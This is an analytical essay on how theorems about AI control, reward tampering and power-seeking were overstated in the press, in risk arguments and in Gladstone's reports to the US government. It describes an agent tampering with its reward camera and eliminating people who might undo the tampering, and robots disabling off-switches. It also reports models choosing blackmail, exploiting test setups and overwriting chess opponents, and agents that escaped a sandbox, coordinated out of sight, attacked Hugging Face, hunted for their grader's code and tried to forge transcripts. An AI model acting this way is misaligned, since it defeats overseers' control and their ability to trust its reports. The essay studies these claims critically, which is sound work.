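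They recognised that Alfonseca and colleagues had tried to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, but replied that an AI could be "engineered to not execute arbitrary subroutines". The paper also quotes Turing's remark that a disciplined person with paper, pencil and rubber is in effect a universal machine. They argued that people can therefore imitate any program too, yet we don't call people unpredictable in principle, because people choose which procedures to follow for reasons.

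Alfonseca and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly, although their paper contains a partial answer. They argue that a machine able to help with epidemics or climate change couldn't be one of the restricted programs that engineers know how to verify. It would take the whole state of the world as input, and its programmers would write it in a general-purpose language.

I think CSER's researchers are right about the logic. Engineers can verify a particular program even if its language could express any program. But verification is harder in practice than their examples suggest. Engineers designed the verified operating system so that they could reason about it, whereas a modern AI system's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a formal definition of harm to check those numbers against. CSER's researchers accept that complex programs may be unpredictable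 in practice, and call this "a great potential source of risk". Turing's theorem doesn't show that engineers can't solve this problem.

### Six assumptions about reward

The second argument appeared in *AI Magazine* in August 2022, in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*. Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, wrote the paper with Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. They consider a very capable reinforcement learning agent that works out how its actions affect its rewards, then plans to maximize its long-term reward.

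The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* explains the argument using the example of an agent that gets a reward when its camera detects a smile. From its experience so far, the agent can't tell whether the reward comes from people smiling or from the camera registering a smile. It can find out by gluing a photograph of a smiling person onto the camera.

Suppose real smiles earn the agent an average reward of 0.6 a minute, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that its reward depends on the camera. The photograph will earn it 1 a minute if so and nothing otherwise. Testing the photograph for one minute has an expected loss of 0.99 × 0.6, or about 0.59, and an expected gain of 0.01 × 0.4, or 0.004, for each minute the agent plans ahead. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent plans more than about two and a half hours ahead.

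If the photograph does work, the agent will have an incentive to protect the camera for as long as it can. It might get rid of anyone who could remove the photograph, and it can always use more energy to make the camera a little safer. People need some of that energy to grow food, so they end up competing for it with a much more capable agent.

Cohen later restated the paper's six assumptions in an essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*. In plainer words, they are:

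1. The agent is at least as good as people at thinking up hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
3. It probably isn't strongly biased against the physical hypothesis (the camera) and in favour of the one its designers intended (real smiles).
4. It can test which hypothesis is right, and the test is cheap whichever one is true.
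5. If no conceivable theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it.
6. The agent can probably beat a weaker player at any game it is possible to win.

Roughly, the first four lead to the experiment with the photograph, and the last two lead to humanity losing the competition for energy.

This argument is carefully laid out, but it isn't a theorem in the sense that Turing's is. Four of its assumptions contain "likely" or "probably", and a conclusion that depends on several likely steps can itself be unlikely. If four steps are independent and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all four are right is only 41%. Cohen also defines a dangerously advanced AI as one that could take over the world if it wanted to. He accepts that, under this definition, the sixth assumption amounts to the claim that the idea of such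 an AI makes sense.

When the assumptions are stated, a designer can try to build a system that violates one. Cohen suggests building agents that care only about the near future, so that the experiment isn't worthwhile for them. He has also designed an agent that works with a human operator inside a sealed room, where it may be possible to prove that the agent can't interfere with its rewards. He doesn't think the argument applies to systems that only imitate people, such as a language model trained only to predict human text.

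### How the conditions disappeared

This time the press release was carefully worded. Oxford's headline used "could", and the text qualified the claims about danger with phrases such as "subject to several assumptions". It ended with the question of whether researchers could design advanced agents that avoid the assumptions, though it didn't list all six.

Cohen was less cautious on Twitter. His thread of 6 September 2022, which Greek Reporter (2022) reproduced in part, began by mentioning "a few (very plausible) assumptions". The sentence that spread furthest was in the third tweet. In it, he claimed that under "the conditions we have identified", the conclusion was much stronger than that of any earlier work, and an existential catastrophe was "not just possible, but likely".

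IFLScience's headline, *Google DeepMind Scientist's Paper Finds AI Existential Catastrophe Not Just Possible*, used the end of that sentence without the beginning. The Independent's headline, *'Existential catastrophe' caused by AI is likely unavoidable, DeepMind researcher warns*, did the same and added "unavoidable". Cohen had used that word, but about the competition for resources. He wrote that losing the competition would be fatal and that winning it would "probably be very hard".

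BGR's *New Paper By Google And Oxford Scientists* (2022) went further, with the headline claim that AI "Will Soon Destroy Mankind". The article reproduced Cohen's tweet with its conditions, but the paragraph above it changed "likely" to "very likely". Cohen had given no date, and later wrote that he suggested no upper limit on how long it might take to get from human-level AI to dangerously advanced AI. Futurism quoted the paper's condition, "If these assumptions hold true", only at the end of its article.

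Motherboard's headline, "Google Deepmind Researcher Co-Authors Paper Saying AI Will Eliminate Humanity", led to a dispute over the word "Deepmind" rather than its prediction. Hutter was a senior researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and a professor at the Australian National University, and the paper listed both affiliations. According to Vice's *DeepMind Says It Had Nothing to Do With Research Paper*, DeepMind said it had been listed in error and asked Motherboard to remove its name. Cohen asked for a similar correction. Motherboard replied that its policy was to correct headlines only for factual errors, and it did not change this one.

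By its own rule, Motherboard should have changed "Will" in "AI Will Eliminate Humanity". The paper's conclusion was that a certain kind of agent would probably have catastrophic effects if six assumptions held, and Motherboard's wording left out both the "probably" and the assumptions. But the follow-up story doesn't mention anyone objecting to "Will".

Cohen and Hutter also left out the assumptions when they summarised their own paper in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation in October 2022. According to their summary, the paper argued that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would "likely be incompatible with the continued ...". They did keep the word "likely" and specify the type of agent.

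### A 39% chance of catastrophe

Turner eventually warned readers not to rely on his theorems, but Cohen used his own paper to estimate the risk of human extinction, in an essay for a prize offered by the Future Fund, a philanthropic organisation. He listed the ways humanity might survive the arrival of dangerously advanced AI, gave each a probability he considered generous, and added up the probabilities.

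| Way to survive | Probability |
|---|---|
| Governments ban the dangerous agents and enforce the ban | 20% |
| One group, or a small alliance, stops everyone else without using dangerously advanced AI | 15% |
| One group, or a small alliance, does so with dangerously advanced AI that stays safe | 13% |
| Hardly anyone runs such agents carelessly, even though it is legal | 3% |
| At least one assumption fails for every agent that careless people run | 10% |
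| Total | 61% |

That leaves at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Adding the probabilities is legitimate because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't be more than the sum of their chances. If the possibilities overlap, the chance of survival is lower than that sum.

The result depends heavily on the individual numbers. Someone who put the chance that an assumption always fails at 30%, instead of 10%, would get a 19% chance of catastrophe. Cohen chose a low number because a single agent for which all six assumptions hold would be enough to kill everyone. He thinks it fairly plausible that some assumptions fail for many agents. For example, he gives a 30% chance that the fourth fails for at least 30% of them, but only a 3% chance that it fails for at least 90%.

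Cohen also treats catastrophe as certain if all of these routes fail, although his assumptions make it only likely. If it were 80% likely in those cases, the total would fall to 31%, which is below the figure in his title. He could answer that many groups would run such agents and that one failure is enough. That would strengthen his argument if the agents' chances of causing a catastrophe were independent, but not if the doubt is about something they all share, such as whether any agent can do everything we can't rule out.

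He describes his paper as the only peer-reviewed argument that an existential catastrophe from AI is likely, and writes that professional computer scientists have "certified" it as valid. A valid argument's conclusion follows from its premises, but the premises may still be false. The essay's title uses peer review to support its number, but the review did not cover the percentages, which appeared later. Of the 61 percentage points, 51 are estimates of how governments, companies and other groups will behave.

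### Does the agent want reward?

Cohen gives most attention to Turner's 2022 objection that a system trained with rewards need not want reward. An advanced agent that isn't trying to get reward has no reason to consider whether its reward comes from people or from the camera.

Cohen accepts that an agent that only plays chess could earn a superhuman amount of reward just by trying to win. But suppose an agent keeps getting new video games and can play each one 50 times. To do well, it has to use the early rounds to find out what earns reward, then do more of that. Cohen concludes that an agent that earns reward extremely well across many settings must be deliberately trying to do so. He expects an agent that learns this strategy from the games to consider it elsewhere and find that it works there too.

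Cohen's critics on Twitter answered that people learn new games by starting with some idea of what counts as success and then adjusting it. He replied that, if reward is the measure of success, looking for what causes success is the same as looking for what causes reward. He wanted readers to regard the question as settled.

I don't think it is settled that a very capable agent would pursue its score by any means, including tampering with the camera. Cohen needs this claim, but his video-game example shows only that a versatile agent must be able to work out what produces a score and then pursue it. People can do this too, but someone playing a new game on a friend's console usually tries to win the game, and doesn't open the console to change the number on the screen. A player who has mastered many games may care about the score only while playing. Training might produce an agent that pursues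 the score by any means, but Cohen's example doesn't show that it must.

Cohen thinks comparisons with people are misleading, because people have innate drives as well as the ones they learn through reward. Evolution could have given people a distaste for pointless pleasure, for instance. This difference does weaken the comparison, but it doesn't establish what goals a machine without innate drives would develop.

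In his essay, Cohen also mentions a simpler safeguard, which is to use an algorithm that stops learning at a certain point. An agent that no longer learns can't experiment to find out where its reward comes from. He expects few developers to accept this limit because continual learning is so useful.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes the disputed condition easier to see. It presents tampering as the uniquely rational choice for an agent that "takes reward maximization seriously", and compares the agent to a trained grizzly bear that has no more reason to perform tricks once it finds out where its trainer keeps the fish. The argument is persuasive for an agent of that kind, but before applying it to a real agent, readers would have to believe that the agent takes reward maximization seriously.

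### Later claims of impossibility

Claims that nobody can control a superintelligence continued after the 2021 coverage. The subtitle of Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023) called such control "impossible". After governments met in Britain in November 2023 to discuss AI safety, a Scientific American article said that "we now know there is no solution" to the control problem.

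The Scientific American article credited this to a 2022 paper by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. But its reason was that making and verifying predictions about AI is "nigh impossible" even with today's systems. That claim is about how little we understand now and doesn't show that no solution exists.

Yampolskiy's paper contains a short argument in the style of Kurt Gödel, who used a self-referring mathematical statement to show that some truths have no proof within a given system. Suppose a machine must obey every order, and you order it to disobey. Whatever it does, it fails to comply. This proves that no machine can follow every possible order, including contradictory ones, and the same is true of a human employee. It does not rule out a machine that follows every order that makes sense and asks what you meant by the others.

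*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies Turing's result more usefully. It uses a reduction like the one for harm to prove that no algorithm can decide, for every agent that an attacker may have modified, whether the agent will ever stop accepting human correction. It also proves that the question becomes decidable over a limited number of future steps, and its abstract reports both results.

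## How did formal results enter risk reports and policy documents?

The power-seeking theorems also appear in the footnotes of longer arguments about AI risk, where few readers will check whether a source supports the claim. Philosophers and machine learning researchers have mostly cited the theorems carefully. A company that wrote two reports for the US State Department was much less careful, although its founders knew the research firsthand.

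### Citations in risk arguments

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the worry as a chain of premises, which *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists in a table. Roughly, the premises are that it will become feasible to build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy and persuasion; that some of these systems will seek power in pursuit of the wrong goals; and that their combined power-seeking will permanently disempower humanity, which will be an existential catastrophe. Each premise is a prediction, so no theorem could establish the whole chain. Carlsmith's bibliography includes both Omohundro's paper on AI drives and Shah's sceptical essay on coherence arguments.

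In a later talk, Carlsmith ended a list of reasons to expect power-seeking with "some formal results". He summarised them as showing that a system that optimises any of a large class of objectives has a strong reason to reach states that give it many more options. "Large class" is modest, and "optimises" keeps part of the assumption about optimal policies, but the summary leaves out the symmetry that the environment must have. Without that symmetry, the claim can fail, as it does for the students who should skip trade school even though it keeps more careers open. The forum critic who had argued with Turner in 2021 responded that very few people probably understood the main theorems or knew which environments they covered.

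Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, keep more of the conditions. They write that if reward functions are picked at random, the optimal policies "statistically tend to move to high-power states" in a wide class of environments. But the phrase "high-power states" is a mistake. Turner had hoped to prove that agents seek the states with the most power, and gave up when Shah found a problem with that claim.

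Ngo and colleagues add, correctly, that the results extend to some policies that aren't optimal. They also say the results extend to agents that learn their own goals, but they don't mention that this extension, by Krakovna and Kramar, holds only if training picks a goal at random from all those that fit the agent's past behaviour.

The same paper cites two other theorems from earlier sections. Ngo and colleagues write that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed agents disabling their off-switches in a theoretical model. A robot in that model does so if it is sure enough of its plan and its user is unreliable, but Russell used the same model to explain why a robot would leave its switch alone. Ngo and colleagues also cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for the claim that an AI which exploits small loopholes in its constraints "may lead to arbitrarily bad outcomes". The word "may" makes the claim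 fair, but the theorem is about goals that leave something out altogether. Their example is an AI whose idea of honesty differs slightly from ours, so applying the theorem to it takes a further step.

The paper's argument depends little on any of these citations. Ngo and colleagues begin with Bostrom's informal thesis and Russell's remark that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". They also argue, as the theorems do not, that because many real tasks require resources, training on those tasks could repeatedly reward an agent for acquiring resources, until it wanted them for their own sake. Researchers can test this claim about how training works.

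Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) cite the formal results most cautiously, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey article for philosophers. They explain instrumental convergence with everyday examples, such as an AI that wants to prove mathematical theorems and could use money to hire assistants. A footnote cites Turner's two papers as "attempts to formally prove" that various behaviours are instrumentally convergent. They also report Carlsmith's estimate of a more than 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070, and advise readers to treat the arguments as "aiming at plausibility rather than very high probability or proof".

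They also raise the main difficulty with counting goals, which is that power may not help with the goals future systems actually have, since human intentions and training methods will probably constrain those goals. Instrumental convergence could therefore be true of most goals but irrelevant to the systems people build. On coherence, they report that Thornley and Bales have shown the link between avoiding manipulation and maximising expected utility to be less straightforward than simple versions of the argument assume.

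### From a podcast to the State Department

Gladstone AI, a safety company founded by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, wrote both State Department reports. Jeremie Harris hosted the Towards Data Science podcast and interviewed Turner after the power-seeking paper appeared at NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference.

Harris wrote in the episode description for *Will powerful AIs tend to seek power?* that "we ought to expect" highly capable AI systems to seek power "by default". The seventh version of Turner's paper has a similar sentence, that under certain symmetries "one should expect optimal policies to seek power". Harris replaced "optimal policies" with "highly capable AI systems", left out the symmetries and added "by default". His examples of the behaviour included preventing shutdown, repurposing resources and causing catastrophes, but a theorem supports only the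 first of these.

The interview was more careful than its description suggests. According to its chapter list, it spent almost eight minutes on optimal policies, four on relaxing the assumptions and six on objections. Anyone who listened to the end would have heard about the conditions, but many more people probably saw the description.

In October 2022, Harris interviewed his brother for an episode titled "Advanced AI may tend to seek power *by default*". In *New Research*, Harris summarised Turner's work as showing that AI agents will tend to seek power for "the overwhelming majority of objectives we might train them to achieve". That summary is further from the theorem than the first description, because "most" in the theorem can mean half, and the word covers rearrangements of a reward function, most of which no developer would choose.

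The episode was mainly about simulations by Edouard Harris, which extended Turner's definition of power to two agents. He compared the set-up to a maze with cheese in it. First, a "human" agent learns the best way to collect the cheese. The researcher then freezes that agent, to represent how slowly people learn compared with computers, and adds an "AI" agent, which learns its own best strategy in a maze that now includes the human. Although the two agents' goals were independent, the same positions tended to be useful to both.

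Edouard Harris called this "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", at least in the settings he had studied. The simulations address a question that Turner's theorems leave open, whether one agent's power comes at another's expense. But POWERplay, the company's software for this work, estimates the value of states in a Markov decision process, using a definition based on Turner's. The experiments therefore calculate what follows in a small model. They can't show that the model describes a trained AI system, because they rely on many of the same idealisations as the theorems.

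### What the two reports claim

Gladstone began work on its recommendations for the State Department in the same month as that episode, according to VentureBeat. Its first report, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*, came a year later, with Jeremie Harris as lead author. Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) write that advanced AI "may become uncontrollable" and turn against people "by default" if its goals aren't precisely aligned with ours. They cite four sources for this: Turner's paper, Carlsmith's report, a researcher's thoughts on DeepMind's alignment strategy, and a paper on AI systems that learned the wrong goal.

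That sentence is qualified by "may" and by an "if" clause about goals. Two pages later they write that, according to a considerable body of research, AI systems above some unknown level of capability "will engage in power seeking behaviors by default". They drop the condition about goals and give no source for the stronger version.

The survey also presents the theorem's main assumption as a description of real machines. Harris and colleagues write that power-seeking incentives appear "because AI systems are optimizers", and that highly optimal strategies tend to keep options open. They cite Turner only for the second claim and state the first, which is the bridging premise, as fact. An appendix goes further, calling these incentives "the mathematical consequences of competent optimization" in answer to a question about whether people are projecting human nature onto machines.

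The theorem is a good answer to that question, since its model contains no human drives. But a competent system needn't follow an optimal policy, and which policy is optimal depends on how the environment is laid out. Harris and colleagues also say that an AI would want more intelligence, resources and influence, but Turner proved no theorem about these. Their main text accurately cites Omohundro's informal argument for most of this list, but their appendix presents all of it as a mathematical result.

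Their account of trained goals is better. They explain that a system may not adopt the goal it was trained on, and give the example of the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. So they avoid assuming that an AI will want its reward, the assumption Turner most criticized in his own paper. But the fact that training doesn't reliably produce the intended goal isn't enough to make "by default" correct. A default is what happens when nobody intervenes, and the theorem can't establish that because it doesn't describe any process that picks a goal.

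The survey's evidence is also less varied than its reference list suggests. Its claim that simple agents "consistently learned to seek" the positions with the most options is based on a forum post co-written by Edouard Harris, who also co-wrote the survey. That work used Turner's definition of power. For the term "power-seeking behaviors", the survey cites the paper by Ngo and colleagues, which also cites Turner. Readers may therefore mistake the three references for independent findings.

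Harris and colleagues write that the most advanced systems "already display early signs of such behavior", and cite a study by Perez and others. Ngo and colleagues describe the same study as finding that larger language models, with more training on human feedback, express a greater desire for resources and for keeping their goals. This citation also overstates its source, because a desire expressed in answer to a question is only some evidence of how a model would act.

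In the second report, *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) recommended a new federal agency to license advanced AI, criminal and civil liability for AI harms, and an international regime to control the supply of AI chips and other inputs. In the first sentence of the executive summary, they write that AI is creating new categories of catastrophic risk comparable to weapons of mass destruction. They cite four sources together: their own survey, Turner's paper, a tweet about malware by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Dario Amodei's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee.

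Turner's paper isn't about weapons, so it could support only the part of the claim about losing control of AI, and only with the bridging premises. It is also the only academic paper among the summary's 14 references, so an official checking them to see whether scientists had established the risk would have found only a single theorem about optimal policies. The other references are company statements, news stories, the tweet, the testimony and two references to Gladstone's own survey.

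The podcast's host helped write both reports, and both cite Turner's paper. The phrase "by default" appears in the podcast and again in the survey. This doesn't prove that the reports took their reading of the paper from the interview, because the brothers knew the research well by then. Turner and colleagues thank Edouard Harris for feedback on the paper, and Harris thanks Turner for reviewing drafts about the simulations. The people summarising the paper left out its conditions even though they had talked to Turner. Turner had also publicly called his original post on the theorems practically irrelevant to alignment six months before Gladstone submitted the survey.

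The table compares the wording in each source.

| Source | Wording | Conditions kept or dropped | Other support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's talk | Systems optimising "a large class" of objectives have a strong reason to seek options | Keeps optimising, drops symmetry | Informal reasons |
| Ngo and colleagues | Optimal policies for random rewards "statistically tend" towards high-power states | Keeps optimality and randomness, reduces symmetry to a "wide class" of environments | Informal argument, tests on language models |
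| Bales and colleagues | "Attempts to formally prove" convergence | Reports no result, so needs none | Everyday examples |
| Harris, interview with Turner | Expect power-seeking from highly capable systems "by default" | Drops optimality and symmetry | None in the description |
| Harris, interview with his brother | "Overwhelming majority" of objectives we might train | Drops both, and strengthens "most" | Simulations |
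| Harris and colleagues, survey | AI "may" turn against people "by default" | Drops symmetry, treats AI systems as optimisers | Carlsmith's report, cases of wrongly learned goals |
| Harris and colleagues, action plan | AI is creating catastrophic risks | Mentions none | Own survey, tweet, testimony |

### What would be left without the theorem?

Bales and colleagues could delete their footnote without changing their argument. Without the formal results, Ngo and colleagues would lose a formal statement of their thesis but keep the informal case, their account of training and the tests on language models. Carlsmith's argument would still need a reason to expect power-seeking, and the informal argument that a machine can't do its job once it is switched off provides one.

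Gladstone's reports would lose more without the theorem. They could still argue that developers can't reliably control what goals a system learns, that systems already exploit their training metrics, and that leading AI companies say they might lose control of future systems. The action plan cites company documents for the last point, and a footnote calls loss of control "a potential failure mode". These are reasons to think that a dangerous AI is possible, and perhaps likely, but they don't show that power-seeking follows mathematically from competence.

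Whether the difference between "could" and "will by default" matters for policy depends on what each measure costs. Suppose a safeguard costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 1,000. It is worth having if the loss is more than 0.1% likely, so an official could adopt it knowing only that the loss is possible. If it costs 300 units, the loss has to be more than 30% likely, and the difference may settle the decision. Gladstone proposed measures of both kinds. An observatory to track advanced AI is cheap, while criminal liability and a licensing agency could change the whole industry.

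Harris and colleagues justify the plan mostly by arguing that severe, uncertain and irreversible risks call for "a wide margin of safety", with several overlapping controls in case one fails. This argument doesn't depend on the theorem. They also admit that some of their recommendations may be flawed and that experts should vet them.

### Complaints about the evidence

In December 2023, leaders of the US House science committee complained to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had just taken on a larger role in AI safety, that findings in the field were often "self-referential" and hadn't been improved by criticism from outside experts. The complaint fits Gladstone's use of Turner's paper better than the paper itself, which passed peer review at a major conference and in whose main proofs nobody has found an error. The survey cites a co-author's forum post to support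 the theorem, and the action plan then cites the survey.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a related criticism in *On the Gladstone Report* (Zvi, 2024), although he mostly agreed with the company's picture of the risks. He thought a government-backed report might help newcomers take those risks seriously, but he judged that this one failed to convince an informed sceptic, because it didn't present its findings in a way that should persuade anyone who wasn't already convinced.

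Reviewers pushed back on the report's wording, but apparently not on its mathematics. Edouard Harris (2025) recalled a lot of resistance behind the scenes to printing words like "extinction" and even "AGI", meaning AI that can match or outperform people across most fields. Such pressure makes a report sound more moderate without making anyone check whether a cited theorem supports the claim it is cited for.

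The most prominent criticism came from Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whose testimony Gladstone had cited beside Turner's paper. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that the pessimistic case "mistakes a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for "definitive proof". He said the argument rests on many hidden assumptions, including that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's research, he said, had found models to be much more psychologically complex. He still thought a more moderate version of the worry described a real risk.

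The theorems state their assumptions, so this isn't quite a criticism of them. The assumptions are hidden when someone cites a theorem without them, as Gladstone did. Thorstad reached a similar conclusion five months later after examining the mathematics.

Readers on an alignment forum disagreed about whether Amodei was being fair. One said that competition for power explains a great deal about markets, biology and computer security, and that an AI with no tendency to compete for power wouldn't be powerful enough to do what people want. Another imagined an AI that writes software and understands that taking over the world would improve its chances of finishing a program. This reader argued that the AI might still just write the code, because training has shaped it to write code and not to maximise the chance that the program gets written. But the reader didn't think this argument was strong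 enough to justify the risk of building a very powerful AI.

They disagree about which strategies a trained system will pursue, and neither could settle this by citing Turner's paper, because both could accept every theorem in it.

### From theorems to observed behaviour

Some writers now rely less on theory. In 2022, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that address global problems, published an article on AI risk that it later said made "a mostly theoretical case" about power-seeking. It has since replaced the article with one that draws on experiments. 80,000 Hours' *Early warning signs that AI systems might seek power* (2025) describes a study in which Anthropic's researchers made AI models choose between failing at a task and succeeding through a harmful action such as blackmail. The models "consistently chose harm over failure". Because the researchers set up that choice, the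 study doesn't measure how often models will face it in ordinary use.

Ngo and colleagues added similar evidence to their paper in March 2025. OpenAI's o1 model, for example, found a setup mistake in its test environment and used it to reach hidden information and complete the task in an unintended way. In another experiment, models playing against a chess program sometimes modified or overwrote their opponent.

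The same update cites a 2025 study, which reported that the value systems of language models conform more closely to the axioms of utility theory as the models become more capable. If this continues, advanced AI may look like an expected utility maximiser. The coherence argument's conclusion would then be true, but the argument would still be flawed, because the study describes a trend in certain models and doesn't show that those models would follow dominated strategies if they violated the axioms.

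The largest case so far is from July 2026, when OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that 533 agents were on the board in the busiest hour, and that more than 90% of them took part. It also reports that METR classified the motives of 100 agents that joined during that hour, and found that 97 were looking for the source code of the program that would grade them, or for information about it.

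These figures do not confirm the power-seeking theorems, because METR counted agents and the theorems are about reward functions. If all the agents came from similar training, 97 agents with the same motive could reflect a single learned tendency. The agents could also have influenced each other on the message board. To learn what most goals lead to, we would need to study systems with many different goals.

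Observation can't confirm a theorem. Turner's results concern optimal policies, which nobody claims these agents followed, so the results would be just as true if every agent had stayed in its sandbox. The break-in can test a premise that connects the theorem to real systems, such as the claim that they will take forbidden steps when those steps help with a task. It supports that claim for these agents in this setting.

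Looking for the grader also better fits Cohen's prediction that a capable agent will investigate where its reward comes from, since it has little to do with keeping options open. The evidence is incomplete even for that prediction, because an agent may want to know how a test is marked only in order to pass it.

The transcripts may also be unreliable. According to MINT Research, at least 20% of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in altering their own transcripts, and one announced on the board that it could insert forged text into its tools' output. METR used AI agents to classify the motives, so an error or forgery in the transcripts could affect the results.

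These are reasons for caution about the exact numbers, but officials don't need exact numbers to act on this incident. Someone deciding whether companies should isolate their test systems better can rely on the fact that hundreds of agents from one company got out of a test and attacked another company's computers, without knowing what is optimal for most reward functions.

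## Were authors, communities or incentives mainly responsible?

It matters who or what caused these results to be cited without their conditions, because the remedies differ. A misleading title is easy to change, but careless citation habits are harder to fix, and neither change will last if people keep benefiting from broad claims.

If authors were mainly responsible, the overstatement should already appear in the paper's title, abstract or first announcement, and later writers should mostly repeat it. If the communities that read and cited the results were responsible, we should find papers that state their results carefully, later citations that overstate them, and corrections that few people notice. If incentives were responsible, similar overstatements should appear among people who have never worked together, especially in places that reward broad claims.

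All three explanations can be true of the same sentence. A press officer who writes "fundamentally impossible" to attract coverage is responding to an incentive, but still chose the words. One way to judge how much incentives mattered is to ask whether someone else in the same job would probably have written something similar.

### Misleading names

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that AI researchers were giving parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". He argued that researchers who do this assume what they ought to be showing, and are most likely to mislead themselves. He suggested calling such a part "G0034" instead, and then trying to convince somebody that it understands anything.

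Turner revived the complaint in a 2024 essay about the language of AI alignment. His list of suspect terms includes "reward", "agent", "optimal" and "power-seeking". The title of his best-known paper, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, uses the last two.

Under McDermott's remedy, Turner would have called the quantity in that paper G0035 instead of POWER. Readers would then have had to ask what G0035 was. It is roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. A machine with high G0035 doesn't sound frightening until someone explains why it would leave people with less control over their lives. Thorstad makes a similar point, noting that an agent can increase its POWER to benefit humanity, drink green tea or save the whales. The philosopher Adam Bales has distinguished three things that "disempowering humanity" might mean, and according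 to Thorstad, the theorem's notion of power matches none of them.

Machine learning has many such names, which Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call "suggestive definitions" in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*. They argue that once someone has given a suggestive term a technical meaning, later authors will confuse readers whether they keep the term or replace it. One of their examples is research on fair algorithms, which borrowed phrases such as "disparate impact" from the law and attached them to simple equations. They think this has misinformed policymakers about how easy it is to build ethical requirements into machine learning.

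Turner also made a much stronger claim, that a lot of the case for expecting AI accidents "comes down to a set of subtle word games". Several readers agreed with him about the names but not about this. We can test whether a particular argument depends on a word by replacing the word. One reader tried this with a well-known argument that a trained AI might seize power to secure its reward, and said the argument worked just as well with "whatever led to reinforcement in training" in place of "reward". Turner disagreed because he thought that, without the word, it would be harder to justify singling out particular guesses about the AI's long-term goals.

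Another reader uses "expectation" to mean a weighted average, has never taken it to imply that a machine is conscious, and didn't want to add a disclaimer every time. This reader would rather people criticised bad steps in arguments than bad vocabulary. That rule is sensible among specialists, but it helps less when an official reads the word "power" in an executive summary without a definition.

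Better names can also be unwieldy. Turner suggested replacing "optimal" with "artifact equilibrated under policy update operations", and a commenter objected that phrases that long use up the working memory people need for thinking. Turner replied that he had meant it for private thought, and wished there were better names for talking to others.

Renaming would have prevented only some of the over-readings. "POWER" and "undecidable" are easy to misread. "Coherence theorem" is misleading in a less obvious way, because readers may assume that several theorems with one label share a conclusion. But misleading words don't explain why people forgot that the off-switch result needs a user who never misjudges the robot's plan. Alignment researchers didn't invent most of the terms on Turner's list, either. They took "reward" and "utility" from machine learning and economics, so one commenter described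 their failure as uncritical acceptance. Turner and his co-authors did, however, choose the name "POWER".

### The demand for a formal reference

Victoria Krakovna, the DeepMind researcher who later extended Turner's theorems with Kramar, wrote in a forum comment that she had often pointed colleagues, especially reinforcement learning specialists, to Turner's paper to explain instrumental convergence. She found that "a formal neurips paper makes a much better reference for that audience" than Omohundro's essay on AI drives. She also thought the work was useful for convincing machine learning researchers that alignment is hard, which could help the field agree not to build artificial general intelligence.

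This was a reasonable choice for those colleagues. Specialists in reinforcement learning work with Markov decision processes all the time, so they can check the definitions and say exactly which assumption they reject. If Omohundro's essay left them unconvinced, they would find it harder to say where they disagreed with him. Krakovna had needed the formal version herself, and in another comment she told Turner that she hadn't understood his theory until he wrote a paper about it.

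Omohundro's essay was about what advanced AI systems would do, while the paper's theorems describe optimal policies in certain models. A colleague who rejects the essay but accepts the theorems has learned something true, but still has the same reasons as before to doubt that real systems will behave as Omohundro predicted. If the colleague now believes that alignment is hard, they must have added their own premise connecting the theorems to real systems or trusted the prestige of the conference.

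A citation can also reach readers who aren't equipped to notice a paper's conditions. Krakovna recommended the paper to people who were equipped to notice them, but Gladstone cited it in the executive summary of a report for government officials, most of whom were not.

Thorstad thinks this kind of demand is why the theorems exist. Informal arguments had failed to persuade sceptics, so, on his account, a growing number of theorists tried to prove the conclusion instead. Turner's recollection is a little different. He felt that instrumental convergence ought to be provable, and in 2019 it was a mystery he wanted to clear up. Both accounts may be right, since people can work on a question out of curiosity while others want the answer to use in an argument.

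The wish for formal support can lead people to cite a theorem for claims it doesn't cover. When someone on a forum asked for evidence that evolved systems often seek power, the person who had made the claim cited Turner's work as "backing up" a larger body of reasoning by analogy. They then said that the main evidence they had in mind was the history of kings and empires. Turner's model doesn't include evolution or human rulers, so we can't use it to judge whether the analogy is a good one.

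Readers can also miss an assumption that an author has stated. When Turner criticized a post about Krakovna's own follow-up theorem, Krakovna replied that the result wasn't meant to apply to language models. She hadn't expected anyone to think it was, because the post explicitly assumed a standard reinforcement learning set-up and never mentioned language models. She offered to say outright that the result didn't cover them. Her expectation was reasonable for careful readers, but her title described a result about "trained agents", and by 2023 many people interested in AI risk would have thought first of language models.

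Turner's later warnings didn't reach everyone, or didn't convince everyone. In 2026 a forum reader objecting to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive still listed the "optimality of power-seeking" among "facts that describe important facets of reality". The reader didn't discuss whether trained systems follow optimal policies.

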